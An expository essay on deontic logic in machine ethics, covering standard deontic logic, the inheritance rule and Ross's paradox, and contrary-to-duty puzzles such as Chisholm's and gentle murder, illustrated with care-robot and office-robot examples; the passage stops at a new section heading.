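# Deontic Logics in Machine Ethics and What They Assume About Morality

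## What deontic logic is and why machines were given one

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. It studies what follows from statements such as "the car must be back by noon", which implies that keeping the car past noon is forbidden. Philosophers developed deontic logic during the twentieth century, mostly to understand moral and legal reasoning. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have also used it in machine ethics, which tries to make machines behave towards people in ethically acceptable ways.

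*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposed that a robot should perform only those actions that it can prove permissible under an ethical code, which people choose and write in a deontic logic. The paper used a pair of hospital robots as its example. It gave several reasons for preferring logic. Moral philosophers already state their theories in sentences and argue from them, and logic had a long record of success in computer science. The main reason, though, was trust. A robot that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one, whereas a proof that it will behave as required would rule out that failure.

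That argument is sound, but a proof covers only what somebody has written down. If the ethical code leaves out a duty, or misdescribes the hospital ward, the robot will derive a wrong permission as easily as a right one. An overseer can read the code and spot the omission. A mistake in the logic itself is harder to spot, because the logic fixes what "obligatory" and "permitted" mean before anyone writes a rule.

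### The operators and where they came from

Deontic logic adds three operators to ordinary logic. Where p is any sentence, Op reads "it is obligatory that p", Pp reads "it is permitted that p" and Fp reads "it is forbidden that p". Only one of them needs to be basic. Logicians usually start from O and, writing ¬ for "not", define the others:

- Pp means ¬O¬p: something is permitted when its opposite is not obligatory.
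- Fp means O¬p: something is forbidden when its opposite is obligatory.

If neither p nor ¬p is obligatory, p is optional.

"Necessary", "possible" and "impossible" fit together in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) says that Islamic thinkers had noticed this resemblance by the tenth century and that Leibniz gave the definitions quite explicitly. The philosopher Ernst Mally published the first symbolic system of deontic logic in 1926. It failed because, as Karl Menger later proved, it implies that something ought to be the case exactly when it is the case.

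Georg Henrik von Wright, a Finnish philosopher, founded modern deontic logic with a paper in the journal *Mind* in 1951. In the reprinted text, *Deontic Logic* (1956), the basic operator, P, attaches to names of kinds of act, such as theft or smoking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *von Wright's 1951 System and SDL* points out that the system therefore cannot express a violated obligation. "Repaying the loan" is not a sentence, so nobody can write "repaying is obligatory, and he did not repay" in this notation. Other logicians soon attached the operators to whole sentences, and von Wright later did the same.

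Computer scientists took an interest in deontic logic from the 1980s on. McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, an overview of the field, describe uses in access control, fault-tolerant systems and databases. A library's database, for example, may contain the rule that borrowers return books within three weeks. The rule still applies when some borrowers don't, so the software needs to distinguish what ought to be the case from what is the case. None of these uses was meant to make a machine moral. In autumn 2005, AAAI, an association of AI researchers, held a symposium on machine ethics. According to *The status of machine ethics* (2007), it brought computer scientists and philosophers together to compare ways of creating an ethical machine. The table of contents that AAAI (2005) published lists one paper on mechanised deontic logic. Other entries include a project for a utilitarian robot,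 a discussion of Asimov's laws of robotics and a comparison of "bottom-up" with "top-down" designs.

### Standard deontic logic

Most later systems extend, weaken or react against one textbook logic, which goes by the name of standard deontic logic (SDL). It contains ordinary propositional logic and two axioms about O, where the arrow means "if ... then":

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq)
- Axiom D, the no-conflict axiom: Op → ¬O¬p

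It also has two rules of inference. Modus ponens is the step from p and p → q to q. Necessitation allows the step from p to Op, but only when p is a theorem.

Under axiom K, if a conditional and its antecedent are both obligatory, so is its consequent. Suppose it ought to be that if a patient falls, a nurse comes. If the patient also ought to fall, odd as that would be, then a nurse ought to come. The no-conflict axiom rules out being obliged both to do a thing and to leave it undone. Necessitation makes every theorem of logic obligatory, but not every truth, since "the patient fell" can be true without being a theorem. The rule does make "the patient fell or did not fall" obligatory. Von Wright rejected this in 1951, holding that a tautologous act need not be obligatory. Later logicians mostly kept the rule for convenience, because it puts SDL in a family of modal logics whose mathematics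 they already understood. With axiom K, it also yields the inheritance rule, by which everything that logically follows from an obligatory thing is obligatory too.

In the logic of necessity, whatever is necessary is true. Deontic logic omits the matching principle for obligation, Op → p, because it would mean that nobody ever breaks a duty.

From the late 1950s, logicians could define when such formulas are true by using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Relative to each world, some worlds are acceptable, meaning that everything obligatory at the original world is done in them. Op is true at a world when p holds in all the worlds acceptable relative to it, Pp when p holds in at least one of them, and Fp when p holds in none.

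For example, a care robot looks after a woman who needs a tablet by eight o'clock. Let t stand for "she has her tablet by eight" and m for "the robot plays music". There are three worlds, and the same two are acceptable from each.

| World | t (tablet by eight) | m (music) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1, the actual world | false | true | no |
| w2 | true | true | yes |
| w3 | true | false | yes |

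Obligations at w1 depend only on the second and third rows, w2 and w3. The tablet arrives in both, so Ot and F¬t are true at w1. Music plays in w2 but not in w3, so Pm and P¬m are both true and music is optional. The tablet has not arrived at w1, but Ot is still true there, so the robot has violated its obligation.

If the neighbours are asleep, w2 is no longer an acceptable world. Only w3 remains, and no music plays in it, so music becomes forbidden. Removing acceptable worlds adds obligations and takes away permissions.

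If w3 is not acceptable either, there are no acceptable worlds. Both t and ¬t then vacuously hold in all acceptable worlds, because there is no acceptable world in which either could fail. Everything becomes obligatory, including both delivering the tablet and not delivering it, and nothing is permitted. SDL prevents this with a condition called seriality, which requires that at least one world be acceptable from every world.

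The no-conflict axiom follows from seriality. Suppose Op is true at some world w. Then p holds in every world acceptable from w, and by seriality there is at least one such world, v. If O¬p were also true at w, both p and ¬p would hold at v. No world contains a contradiction, so O¬p is false at w.

Much of the everyday picture of morality depends on the no-conflict axiom. People tend to sort acts into the obligatory, the optional and the forbidden, with each act in exactly one category. Given the definitions above, it follows by logic alone that every act belongs to at least one category. The further claim that no act belongs to more than one is equivalent to the no-conflict axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows.

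Before anyone used acceptable worlds to interpret deontic logic, von Wright had considered the same question of whether an act and its omission could both be forbidden. He saw that different analogies led to different answers. A proposition and its negation cannot both be impossible, but a property and its negation can both be empty if nothing exists. The second case has the same structure as a world with no acceptable alternatives. He admitted that intuition gave no clear answer, so he rephrased the question. If the omission is forbidden, the act is obligatory, so forbidding both would make the act obligatory and forbidden. Here, he wrote, "an appeal to ordinary language will, I think, be decisive", because people would not accept that use of the words.

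This is weak support for an axiom. Someone who has made two promises and can keep only one may well say that she is obliged both to do something and not to do it, and nobody will think she has misused English. McNamara and Prakken report that many philosophers and deontic logicians think SDL does not adequately account for genuine moral dilemmas. Von Wright himself noted that duties may be relative to a moral code, so one code may require what another forbids. A machine that must follow both a hospital's code and a patient's religion would then need a separate O operator for each, or it would violate the axiom whenever the two conflicted.

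### Some terms from ethics

Describing what a logic assumes about morality requires a few terms from moral philosophy. Two name views about which acts are right, and the rest concern what moral language is.

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. Utilitarianism, its best-known form, holds that we should bring about the greatest overall well-being, a goal that suits arithmetic. *Computational Machine Ethics*, a survey by Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), describes an early program called Jeremy. For each action and each person affected, the user enters a rough estimate of the pleasure or displeasure and how likely it is. The program then returns the action with the highest net total.

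Deontology is the view that an act is right when it conforms to the moral rules or duties that apply to it. Some of these duties belong to particular people. A father, for example, has obligations to his own child that he does not have to a stranger's. SDL cannot express this directly because, as Bringsjord and colleagues remark, its formulas contain no agents or actions, only states of affairs that ought to hold. Despite the similar names, deontic logic is not specific to deontology, since consequentialists also have obligations and can write them with the same O.

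Cognitivism is the view that moral sentences express beliefs, which can be true or false. On this view, "lying is wrong" describes something, correctly or incorrectly, just as "lying is common" does. Non-cognitivists hold that such a sentence expresses an attitude, a plan or a command, and nobody calls the command "don't lie" true. In logic, "not", "and" and "if" are defined by how they combine truths and falsehoods. Cognitivists can apply these definitions directly to moral sentences, but non-cognitivists have to explain what the words do when they combine commands.

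Moral realism goes further than cognitivism. Realists think that some moral sentences are true and that their truth does not depend on anyone's opinions. Error theorists are cognitivists but not realists. They think that moral sentences are claims about moral facts, but that there are no such facts, so all claims of duty are false.

Zhong and colleagues cover theories of right action but not metaethics, the part of philosophy that debates cognitivism and realism. That scope is reasonable for a survey of working systems, but anyone who installs a deontic logic also adopts some of its metaethical assumptions, whether or not they mean to.

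### What a formalism commits its users to

A semantic commitment of a formalism is something that must be true of morality, or of the meaning of moral words, for the formalism's rules to be correct. It is easy to attribute too many of these commitments to a formalism, because three different things can look alike.

The formalism entails some claims about morality. Anyone who uses SDL to reason about morality accepts that no two duties contradict each other, since otherwise axiom D would lead from truths to falsehoods. Less obviously, they accept that something is obligatory, even if only a tautology, so an error theorist cannot use SDL as it stands. Dropping necessitation does not fully solve her problem, because the definition of P still implies that if nothing is obligatory, everything is permitted, and a claim of permission looks like another moral claim she wanted to deny.

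Other claims come from the usual reading of the symbols. The formulas require neither cognitivism nor realism, but textbooks suggest the first, and perhaps the second, when they call Op "true at a world" and speak of the worlds that "are" acceptable. Žarnić's *Deontic logic as a study of conditions of rationality in norm-related activities* takes up a programme from von Wright's last works, in which deontic logic studies the conditions that rational norm-giving must satisfy. On this reading, the no-conflict axiom requires lawmakers not to issue orders that nobody could jointly obey. A non-cognitivist can accept that requirement without difficulty, because it does not describe a moral fact.

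Some claims come from whoever uses the logic. SDL does not specify what makes a world acceptable, and recent systems fill this gap in opposite ways. In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) makes an action obligatory when it maximises expected "deontic value", which combines how desirable its outcomes are with how likely they are. This consequentialist rule comes from Cignarale's definition of obligation, not from the operator O. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) builds on Kant's test of whether a person could will their principle of action as a universal law. Its operators apply to an act together with its purpose, such as making a false promise in order to get travel money. Yet it defines "impermissible" as "not permissible" and "obligatory" as "impermissible to omit", just as von Wright did. Kantians and expected-value maximisers can both accept these definitions, so the definitions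 do not decide between them.

Researchers often disagree about whether a given assumption belongs to the logic or to its customary reading, and the answer changes when a system replaces SDL's possible worlds with something else.

### Three families of systems

SDL cannot represent agents, time or beliefs. Bringsjord and colleagues already knew that it can also produce a contradiction once someone has failed in a duty, a problem known as Chisholm's puzzle. Engineers have therefore extended SDL or worked around it in three main ways.

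Theorem provers are programs that search for a proof of a given statement or check an existing one. The engineer encodes the axioms and rules of a deontic logic, adds the ethical code and the facts, and asks whether "this act is permitted" follows. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Zhong and colleagues describe a divine-command logic for a war-fighting robot in which a program could check proofs but not find them, although the robot would need a program to find the proof to determine whether it may destroy a building.

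Event calculi are logics for describing which events happen, when they happen, and what is true as a result. The deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) adds operators for obligation, belief and intention. Researchers have used it to formalise the doctrine of double effect, which allows an act with a harmful side effect only if, among other conditions, the agent does not intend the harm. A logic can express this doctrine only if it can represent intention.

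A logic program consists of facts and if–then rules from which a solver computes conclusions. In answer set programming (ASP), the form most common in machine ethics, the solver returns those conclusions as one or more sets of statements. Such a program may contain no deontic operator, only an ordinary predicate with a name like "impermissible". The families of formalisms overlap. For example, one of the best-known ethical event calculi runs as an answer set program.

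The survey by Zhong and colleagues classifies all three as top-down methods, in which designers supply the principles. Bottom-up methods learn from examples of human judgement, and hybrids combine the two. Logic-based work makes up roughly half the entries in the survey's table of decision methods, though much of it uses no deontic logic. Logic-based methods are attractive because people can trace a verdict back to the rules behind it. But engineers must encode all the relevant knowledge by hand, and some projects stop at a formalisation that nobody has fully implemented. Learned systems give answers in situations that no rule-writer foresaw, but those answers are hard to explain.

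*Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (Vishwanath and Slavkovik, 2025), a position paper, notes that work in machine ethics increasingly uses machine learning. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed rules require the designer to capture the full moral complexity of a situation in advance, which is hardly possible for a general-purpose system. The paper's proposed solution still uses deontic logic, but only to work out which types of action are permitted. A separate component, which may be a learned model, chooses among them.

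New deontic systems also keep appearing. *Formal Raising* (2026) discusses a logic of obligation over time for verifying fairness and explainability. It also discusses a project that classifies a machine's actions as obligatory, permissible or forbidden and then checks its behaviour against the classification. *NAEL* (2025) joins a deontic module to a calculus of uncertain belief. It uses O, P and F, and adopts the principle that whatever is obligatory is permitted as one of the "standard deontic rationality axioms". Given the definition of P, that principle is the no-conflict axiom.

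## The rule that passes obligation on to logical consequences

In symbols, the inheritance rule is that if p → q is a theorem, then so is Op → Oq. The proof in SDL takes four lines.

1. p → q. Assume that this is a theorem.
2. O(p → q). This follows from line 1 by necessitation.
3. O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). This is axiom K.
4. Op → Oq. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by modus ponens.

The proof doesn't use the no-conflict axiom, so someone who drops that axiom to allow moral dilemmas still has the inheritance rule. Von Wright's 1951 system has the rule too, although he rejected necessitation. Hansen's *The Paradoxes of Deontic Logic* gives axioms for that system under which O(p & q) implies Op, and logically equivalent sentences can replace each other after O. If p logically implies q, then p is equivalent to q & p, so Op implies O(q & p), which implies Oq. Danielsson's *Alf Ross igen* (2008)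 remarks that not much remains of von Wright's logic without this principle.

The rule is just as hard to avoid with possible worlds. If p holds in every acceptable world, and q holds wherever p does, then q holds in every acceptable world. But the rule applies only when q follows logically from p. Mailing a letter uses up a stamp, yet "if the letter is mailed, a stamp is used" is not a theorem, so the rule does not turn an obligation to mail the letter into an obligation to use a stamp.

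People rely on this kind of inference all the time. Cariani (2013), in *'Ought' and Resolution Semantics*, gives the example of pet owners, who ought to give their animals non-poisonous food and therefore ought to give them food. For prohibitions, the rule works in reverse, so if p implies q and q is forbidden, p is forbidden. In Hansen's example, a ban on stealing also covers stealing by readers of Proust. Similarly, a robot that must not enter a patient's room must not enter it while playing music. Without the rule, designers would have to write a separate norm for every such variation.

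### Ross's letter

The best-known objection to the rule was first raised against a method for drawing conclusions from commands, which are neither true nor false. In the 1930s Walter Dubislav and Jørgen Jørgensen had suggested taking the sentence that describes the command's fulfilment, inferring another sentence from it in the usual way, and turning the result back into a command. In 1941 the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross applied this method to "Post the letter!" Since "the letter is posted" implies "the letter is posted or burned", the method yields "Post the letter or burn it!" Anyone who burns the letter has satisfied that command. As Hansen points out, even the worst behaviour will satisfy infinitely many commands derived in this way, which makes them poor guides to action.

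Ross's argument depends on what replaces truth in a logic of commands. One candidate is satisfaction, where an inference is good if satisfying the first command guarantees satisfying the second. Ross's inference passes this test, because whoever posts the letter has posted or burned it. The other candidate is validity, in the sense that a law is valid, where an inference is good if the second command is in force whenever the first is. Ross's inference seems to fail this test, because someone who orders a letter posted has not put into force an order that burning it would satisfy. Ross thought that people who reason from commands have validity in mind, so a logic of satisfaction does not capture their reasoning.

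Vranas (2010), in *Imperatives, Logic of*, argues that intuitions about the letter conflict irresolvably because "being in force" can mean two things. For Vranas, a command is binding when a reason supports it. Vranas (2011), in *New Foundations for Imperative Logic II*, considers a promise to post a letter. The promise is a reason to post or burn the letter rather than do neither, but it is not a reason to post or burn it as one chooses. Ross's inference therefore preserves weak support but not strong support, which requires a reason to be indifferent between the ways of complying. The strong reading blocks Ross's inference, but it also blocks every other inference from one unconditional command to a different one, so even "run" does not strongly follow from "run and smile".

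Deontic logicians applied the example to statements about what ought to be. Let m stand for "the letter is mailed", b for "the letter is burned" and ∨ for "or". Since m → (m ∨ b) is a theorem, the inheritance rule gives Om → O(m ∨ b). Von Wright first called this result odd, but after he came to see deontic logic as a set of rules for rational norm-giving, he called it "not in the least paradoxical".

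### Credit for a burned letter

Suppose an office robot has two duties, to mail a letter and to water the plants. A monitor checks the robot's log against a list of obligations and reports the percentage fulfilled. To make the list more thorough, the designer used a theorem prover to add some consequences of the two duties. One of them, "the letter is mailed or the plants are not watered", comes from *A semantics for obligations* (2008).

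On Monday the robot burns the letter and ignores the plants. On Tuesday it waters the plants and leaves that day's letter in a drawer.

| Obligation | Origin | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | duty | no | no |
| w | duty | no | yes |
| m ∨ b | derived from m | yes | no |
| m ∨ ¬w | derived from m | yes | no |
| w ∨ ¬m | derived from w | yes | yes |

The robot scores 60 percent for Monday, when it did neither of its duties and destroyed a letter, and 40 percent for Tuesday, when it did one of them.

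Counting more consequences does not fix the score. If the monitor counts every logically distinct obligation that its vocabulary can express, any day on which the robot neglects a duty scores exactly 50 percent, whether the robot forgot the plants or burned the letter. In SDL, a proposition is obligatory if it holds at every acceptable world, regardless of whether it holds at the unacceptable ones. For any unacceptable world, the obligatory propositions can therefore be paired so that the two in each pair differ only at that world, which means exactly half of them hold there.

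A monitor that only checks whether the robot fulfilled all its obligations does not have this problem, because the derived obligations cannot change its verdict. If the robot mailed the letter and watered the plants, every consequence of those duties is also true. If it did not mail the letter, m is still on the list and unfulfilled.

Hansen describes a reading of O that fits this second monitor, on which Op means that p is necessary for satisfying all the demands of some authority, not that p is sufficient for satisfying any of them. Burning the letter makes it true that the letter is mailed or burned, which is necessary, but it also makes full compliance impossible. *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020) gives an example in which a rescuer has to block one of two shafts to save trapped miners from a flood. A rescuer who blocks the wrong shaft has still blocked a shaft, but has killed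 everyone and had no reason at all to do it. The post treats this as a counterexample to the rule but suggests that the issue may be largely terminological, which it is if O is read as "necessary".

The derived obligation becomes dangerous when it is separated from the original one. A planner that receives only O(m ∨ b) may burn the letter because that is quicker. Persson's *Alf Ross' paradox* discusses a principle of Danielsson's that creates another danger: if you ought to do a or b, and you don't do a, you ought to do b. Together with the inheritance rule, this principle makes it obligatory to burn a letter you ought to post but don't. SDL does not contain the principle, since deriving Ob from O(m ∨ b) requires O¬m, and the fact ¬m is not enough. But an engineer might well add it for a robot instructed to call the nurse or, failing that, the doctor.

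Some duties offer a choice. *A semantics for obligations* notes that it is reasonable to require someone to call an ambulance or give first aid after an accident, and then either act deserves credit. The formula O(p ∨ q) looks the same whether a person issued it as a choice or a prover derived it from Op. A monitor that gives partial credit therefore needs a record of which norms people issued, and should score only those.

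### Keeping the rule or replacing it

Many defenders of the rule say that O(m ∨ b) is true but misleading to assert. They appeal to the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the conversation requires. Someone who says "she ought to mail the letter or burn it" suggests that she has a choice, since a speaker who knew that she ought to mail it would have said so. "Everyone is Italian or French" is equally odd to say when everyone is Italian, but nobody takes that as a reason to reject the inference from "Everyone is Italian."

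Cariani tests this comparison by putting the sentences after "I doubt that". "I doubt that everyone is Italian or French; in fact, everyone is Italian" is incoherent, but "I doubt that Lynn ought to wear a tie or a scarf; in fact, she ought to wear a scarf" makes sense. If the choice were only a conversational suggestion, the second remark should sound as incoherent as the first. The test is good evidence that the English word "ought" does not obey the inheritance rule, but weaker evidence about O, which logicians can define as they like. If Grice's explanation is applied to a machine, the fault lies with whoever shows O(m ∨ b) to a reader or awards points for it, which seems right for the office robot.

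According to Hansen, Danielsson proposed restricting the rule so that O(p & q) yields Op only if q could be true without p, and p and q could both be false. This blocks the usual derivation, which treats m (mailing the letter) as (m ∨ b) & m, where b is burning it, because the letter cannot be mailed without being mailed or burned. Hansen avoids the restriction by adding an unrelated duty, c, to write another letter. The combined duty m & c is equivalent to (m ∨ b) & ((m ∨ ¬b) & c). The second part can be true without the first, if the agent writes the new letter and neither mails nor burns the old one. Both parts are false if the agent does none of these things. The restricted rule therefore applies, and O(m ∨ b) follows again. The restriction also blocks a useful inference, from a ban on stealing to a ban on stealing by readers of Proust.

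A more radical option is neighbourhood semantics, which lists the obligatory propositions at each world directly instead of deriving them from a set of acceptable worlds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its weakest logic keeps only the rule that if two propositions are logically equivalent and one is obligatory, so is the other. Ross's inference is then invalid, but so are some good inferences, and the logician must decide which of those to restore and how. Answer set programs can avoid the problem more simply by admitting only alternatives that have a basis in the stored knowledge, as in *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025).

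Cariani's own proposal makes obligation depend on a list of mutually exclusive options, a ranking of them, and a benchmark that separates the permissible options from the rest. An agent ought to do something if three conditions hold:

- Each option settles whether the agent does it.
- Every top-ranked option is a way of doing it.
- Every option that is a way of doing it reaches the benchmark.

Suppose the options are to mail the letter, leave it on the desk, or burn it, and only mailing it reaches the benchmark. "Mail it" meets all three conditions, but "mail it or burn it" fails the third because burning is impermissible. Pet owners still ought to feed their animals, as long as poisoning them is not one of the options.

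The proposal also handles the case of Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but will probably never write the review if he accepts. He ought to accept and write, but many people deny that he ought to accept, since accepting without writing would be the worst outcome. These two judgments are inconsistent under the inheritance rule, because accepting and writing entails accepting.

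The result now depends on which options are on the list. If the only options are mailing the letter and leaving it intact, "mail it or burn it" passes all three conditions and Ross's inference is allowed again. Cariani answers that saying the sentence aloud puts burning on the list. A robot's planner doesn't add options this way unless somebody builds in a mechanism for it. Dowell and Bronfman, in *Flexible Contextualism, Contrastivism, Inheritance, and Iffy ‘Ought’s*, reply that the puzzles can be solved without rejecting inheritance, and that rejecting it creates new puzzles for Cariani. *Coarse deontic logic* presents a family of formal logics based on Cariani's proposal and on a later criticism by Dowell and Bronfman.

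### The Good Samaritan

The logician Arthur Prior found a second problem with the rule in 1958, involving "and". In his example, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this is written as O(h & r), where h is "Jones helps Smith" and r is "Smith has been robbed", the rule implies O(r), meaning that Smith ought to have been robbed.

Here the problem is probably the translation rather than the rule. The words "who has been robbed" identify the situation Jones is in, not part of what he ought to bring about. Cariani, who rejects the inheritance rule, finds this diagnosis convincing for a version of the puzzle. An engineer can apply it by leaving the robbery outside the obligation operator and writing r → Oh. This remedy fails for Forrester's gentle murder, because the act required of the wrongdoer itself implies the wrong.

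The prohibition form of the rule causes more trouble for a machine that checks descriptions of whole situations. Suppose it is forbidden that a patient falls. "The patient has fallen and the robot helps her up" and "the patient has fallen and the robot leaves her there" both imply that she has fallen, so both are forbidden. A robot that acts only when it can prove such a description permissible will not help her up.

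### Permission to choose

A guest who hears "You may have tea or coffee" can normally infer that tea is allowed and that coffee is allowed. Philosophers call this free-choice permission. SDL does not support the inference, because P(t ∨ c) is true if at least one acceptable world contains tea or coffee, so it can be true even when no acceptable world contains coffee.

The obvious repair, adding the principle that P(p ∨ q) implies both Pp and Pq, makes everything permitted once any one thing is. The inheritance rule has a counterpart for permission, by which anything that follows from a permitted thing is permitted. If mailing the letter is permitted, so is mailing or burning it, and the new principle then makes burning it permitted. The same argument works for any act in place of burning. Since the no-conflict axiom lets us derive Pm from Om, even a duty to mail the letter would be enough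 to permit burning it.

A designer who keeps SDL can write the two permissions separately, as Pt & Pc. This leaves open whether the guest may have both drinks, as the English sentence arguably does.

### What obligation attaches to

SDL assumes that real obligations obey the inheritance rule. People can accept this under any moral theory if they read Op as "p is necessary for full compliance", but not if they read it as a duty that someone can discharge and earn credit for discharging. The formulas do not determine which reading is right, and the office monitor went wrong by using the second reading with a logic that suits the first.

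The commitment comes from attaching obligation to propositions. SDL distinguishes propositions only by the worlds in which they are true, so it ignores how they came to be true. For example, "the letter is mailed or burned" does not specify which of the two happened.

The problem can remain even when O is attached to actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a logic in which an action is obligatory if omitting it always leads to a violation. If every way of not mailing the letter leads to a violation, then so does every way of neither mailing nor burning it, so it is again obligatory to mail or burn the letter.

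The philosopher Kit Fine's truthmaker semantics specifies which actions exactly comply with a command. Burning the letter exactly complies with "mail it or burn it" but not with "mail it", and this difference can block Ross's inference. However, logically equivalent sentences may no longer be interchangeable after O. Even "she mails the letter" and "she mails the letter and it rains, or she mails it and it doesn't rain" can then express different obligations.

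## Obligations that arise from a violation

SDL can describe the violation of an obligation, such as the care robot's failure to deliver a tablet by eight, but it is much worse at describing what ought to happen next. Most codes of conduct contain duties that apply when someone has violated another duty, which logicians call contrary-to-duty obligations. For example, someone who hurts a friend should apologise, and a borrower who returns a book late must pay a fine.

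Even a machine that behaves perfectly will face obligations that arise from violations, because the people around it will violate norms. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) expects that people will ask machines to do things that violate a norm. It argues that a person may require this if she understands that a violation will occur and accepts liability for it. The machine then needs to know which duties apply during and after the violation. *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act* (2025) finds several such duties in the EU's AI Act, some of which involve two parties. For example, if a body that assesses AI systems fails in its duties, the authority responsible for it acquires a new one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* gives a simpler example, in which a car's doors ought to be closed and, if they aren't, a warning light ought to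 come on.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a short story that SDL cannot represent properly:

1. A man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he lets them know beforehand.
3. If he stays at home, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He stays at home.

The sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Let h stand for "he goes to help" and t for "he tells them he is coming". In SDL, the O in a conditional can go in front of the whole sentence or its second half, which gives three translations worth considering.

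| Sentence | Following the English | O in front of both conditionals | O inside both conditionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Oh | Oh | Oh |
| 2 | O(h → t) | O(h → t) | h → Ot |
| 3 | ¬h → O¬t | O(¬h → ¬t) | ¬h → O¬t |
| 4 | ¬h | ¬h | ¬h |
| Result | contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

The literal translation of the English produces a contradiction. Axiom K takes us from Oh and O(h → t) to Ot. Modus ponens takes us from ¬h and ¬h → O¬t to O¬t. The no-conflict axiom does not allow both Ot and O¬t.

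With O in front of both conditionals, the contradiction disappears, but sentence 3 becomes redundant. "If he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them" is true whenever he goes, so the inheritance rule makes it obligatory if going is obligatory. The same reasoning makes "if he doesn't go, he tells them" obligatory, so the formula gives the man no guidance about what to do if he stays at home. With O inside both conditionals, sentence 2 is redundant, because an "if ... then" sentence of ordinary logic is true whenever its first half is false. If he stays at home, it is therefore true that if he goes, he ought to tell them, and also that if he goes, he ought not to tell them.

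Dropping the no-conflict axiom does not help much, because the man would still have both a duty to tell his neighbours and a duty not to, although nothing in the story suggests a dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone now accepts Chisholm's conclusion that no combination of a one-place O with the ordinary "if ... then" can express sentence 3.

### Two kinds of detachment

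The usual remedy is a two-place operator, O(q|p), which means that if p, then q is obligatory. Logicians treat it as a unit instead of building it from O and an arrow. An unconditional duty Op is the special case O(p|⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology. Chisholm's conditionals are then O(t|h) and O(¬t|¬h). Neither follows from the other sentences, and the sentences do not yet contradict one another.

But the man wants to know whether to pick up the phone, and for that he needs an unconditional answer. Two rules could supply one:

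- Factual detachment: from p and O(q|p), infer Oq.
- Deontic detachment: from Op and O(q|p), infer Oq.

In Chisholm's story, factual detachment gives O¬t (the man ought not to call) because he isn't going, while deontic detachment gives Ot (he ought to call) because he ought to go. Any logic with both rules and the no-conflict axiom therefore makes the story contradictory again. *Dyadic Deontic Detachment* (Loewer and Belzer 1983) describes how logicians divided over which rule to keep.

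Peter Mott, Brian Chellas and Azizah al-Hibri built systems with factual detachment. Defenders of this approach usually read O(q|p) as "if p, then Oq", with a stronger conditional than the ordinary one. They hold that the man's duty to call if he goes does not apply when he stays at home. This seems right about the phone call, since announcing a visit and then staying at home would leave his neighbours waiting for help. However, the approach makes it very easy to acquire duties by planning to do wrong. If I have promised to help a friend on Friday and am not going to, factual detachment gives me a duty to apologise on Saturday, even while I could still keep the promise. The duty to keep the promise also remains, and SDL combines the two into a duty to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

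David Lewis, Bengt Hansson and others developed logics with deontic detachment instead. In most of them, O(q|p) is true when q holds in the best of the worlds where p holds. On this view, the man who fails to go still ought to go, so he still has the duties that come with going. But it is hard to explain what a conditional duty is for if its condition can come true without any duty following. Loewer and Belzer object that "Arabella ought to buy a train ticket to visit her grandmother" is about Arabella's duties in this world, which may be far from perfect. Worlds in which nobody has ever done anything wrong may have little bearing on it.

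Many supporters of deontic detachment therefore allow a restricted form of factual detachment, which requires p to be settled as well as true. "Settled" can mean that nobody can now change it. Once Friday has passed, the broken promise is settled, and the duty to apologise becomes unconditional. The duty to keep the promise lapses at the same moment, because nothing that happens afterwards can fulfil it.

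### Gentle murder

In 1984 James Forrester found a simpler case that is harder to solve. Smith should not kill Jones, but if he does, he should kill him gently. Let k be "Smith kills Jones" and g "Smith kills Jones gently". Since killing gently is a way of killing, g → k counts as a theorem. Van der Torre and Tan (2000), in *Two-Phase Deontic Logic*, set out the derivation in SDL:

1. O¬k. Smith ought not to kill Jones.
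2. k → Og. If he kills him, he ought to do so gently.
3. k. He kills him.
4. Og. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. Ok. This follows from line 4 by the inheritance rule.

Lines 1 and 5 together violate the no-conflict axiom. Chisholm's man had conflicting duties about a phone call, but Smith ends up with a duty to commit the murder itself. The remedy for the Good Samaritan paradox does not help, because "kills gently" includes the killing.

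Hector-Neri Castañeda called this the deepest paradox of deontic logic, as Joaquin (2023) notes in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Joaquin argues that the paradox is ill-formulated. Others reject a step in the derivation. Lou Goble rejects the inheritance rule, which removes line 5. Prakken and Sergot (1997), in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, reply that someone under orders not to kill must surely be able to infer that he should not kill by strangling. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong takes the rule to be about an event: there is a murder, and it ought to be gentle. It does not follow that the event ought to be a murder. This analysis requires a logic that can refer to individual events and attach O to only one of their properties.

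The two-place operator gives O(¬k|⊤) and O(g|k), which do not conflict as long as factual detachment is restricted. Van der Torre and Tan show that the contradiction can still be derived in another way. Suppose a logic has the inheritance rule and also lets a general duty carry over to more specific circumstances if someone can still fulfil it there. People use this second principle when they infer from "don't kill Jones" that Smith mustn't kill him in the morning. By inheritance, the duty not to kill implies a duty not to kill gently. That duty carries over to the circumstances in which Smith kills Jones, since he could kill him brutally. So if Smith kills Jones, he ought not to do it gently, but by O(g|k) he ought to do it gently.

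Their solution lets a reasoner first apply a duty to specific circumstances and then draw weaker consequences from it, but not in the reverse order. Two versions of the obligation operator record which of these two phases a formula belongs to. The drawback is that whether an obligation may serve as a premise depends on how it was derived.

### Exceptions and breaches

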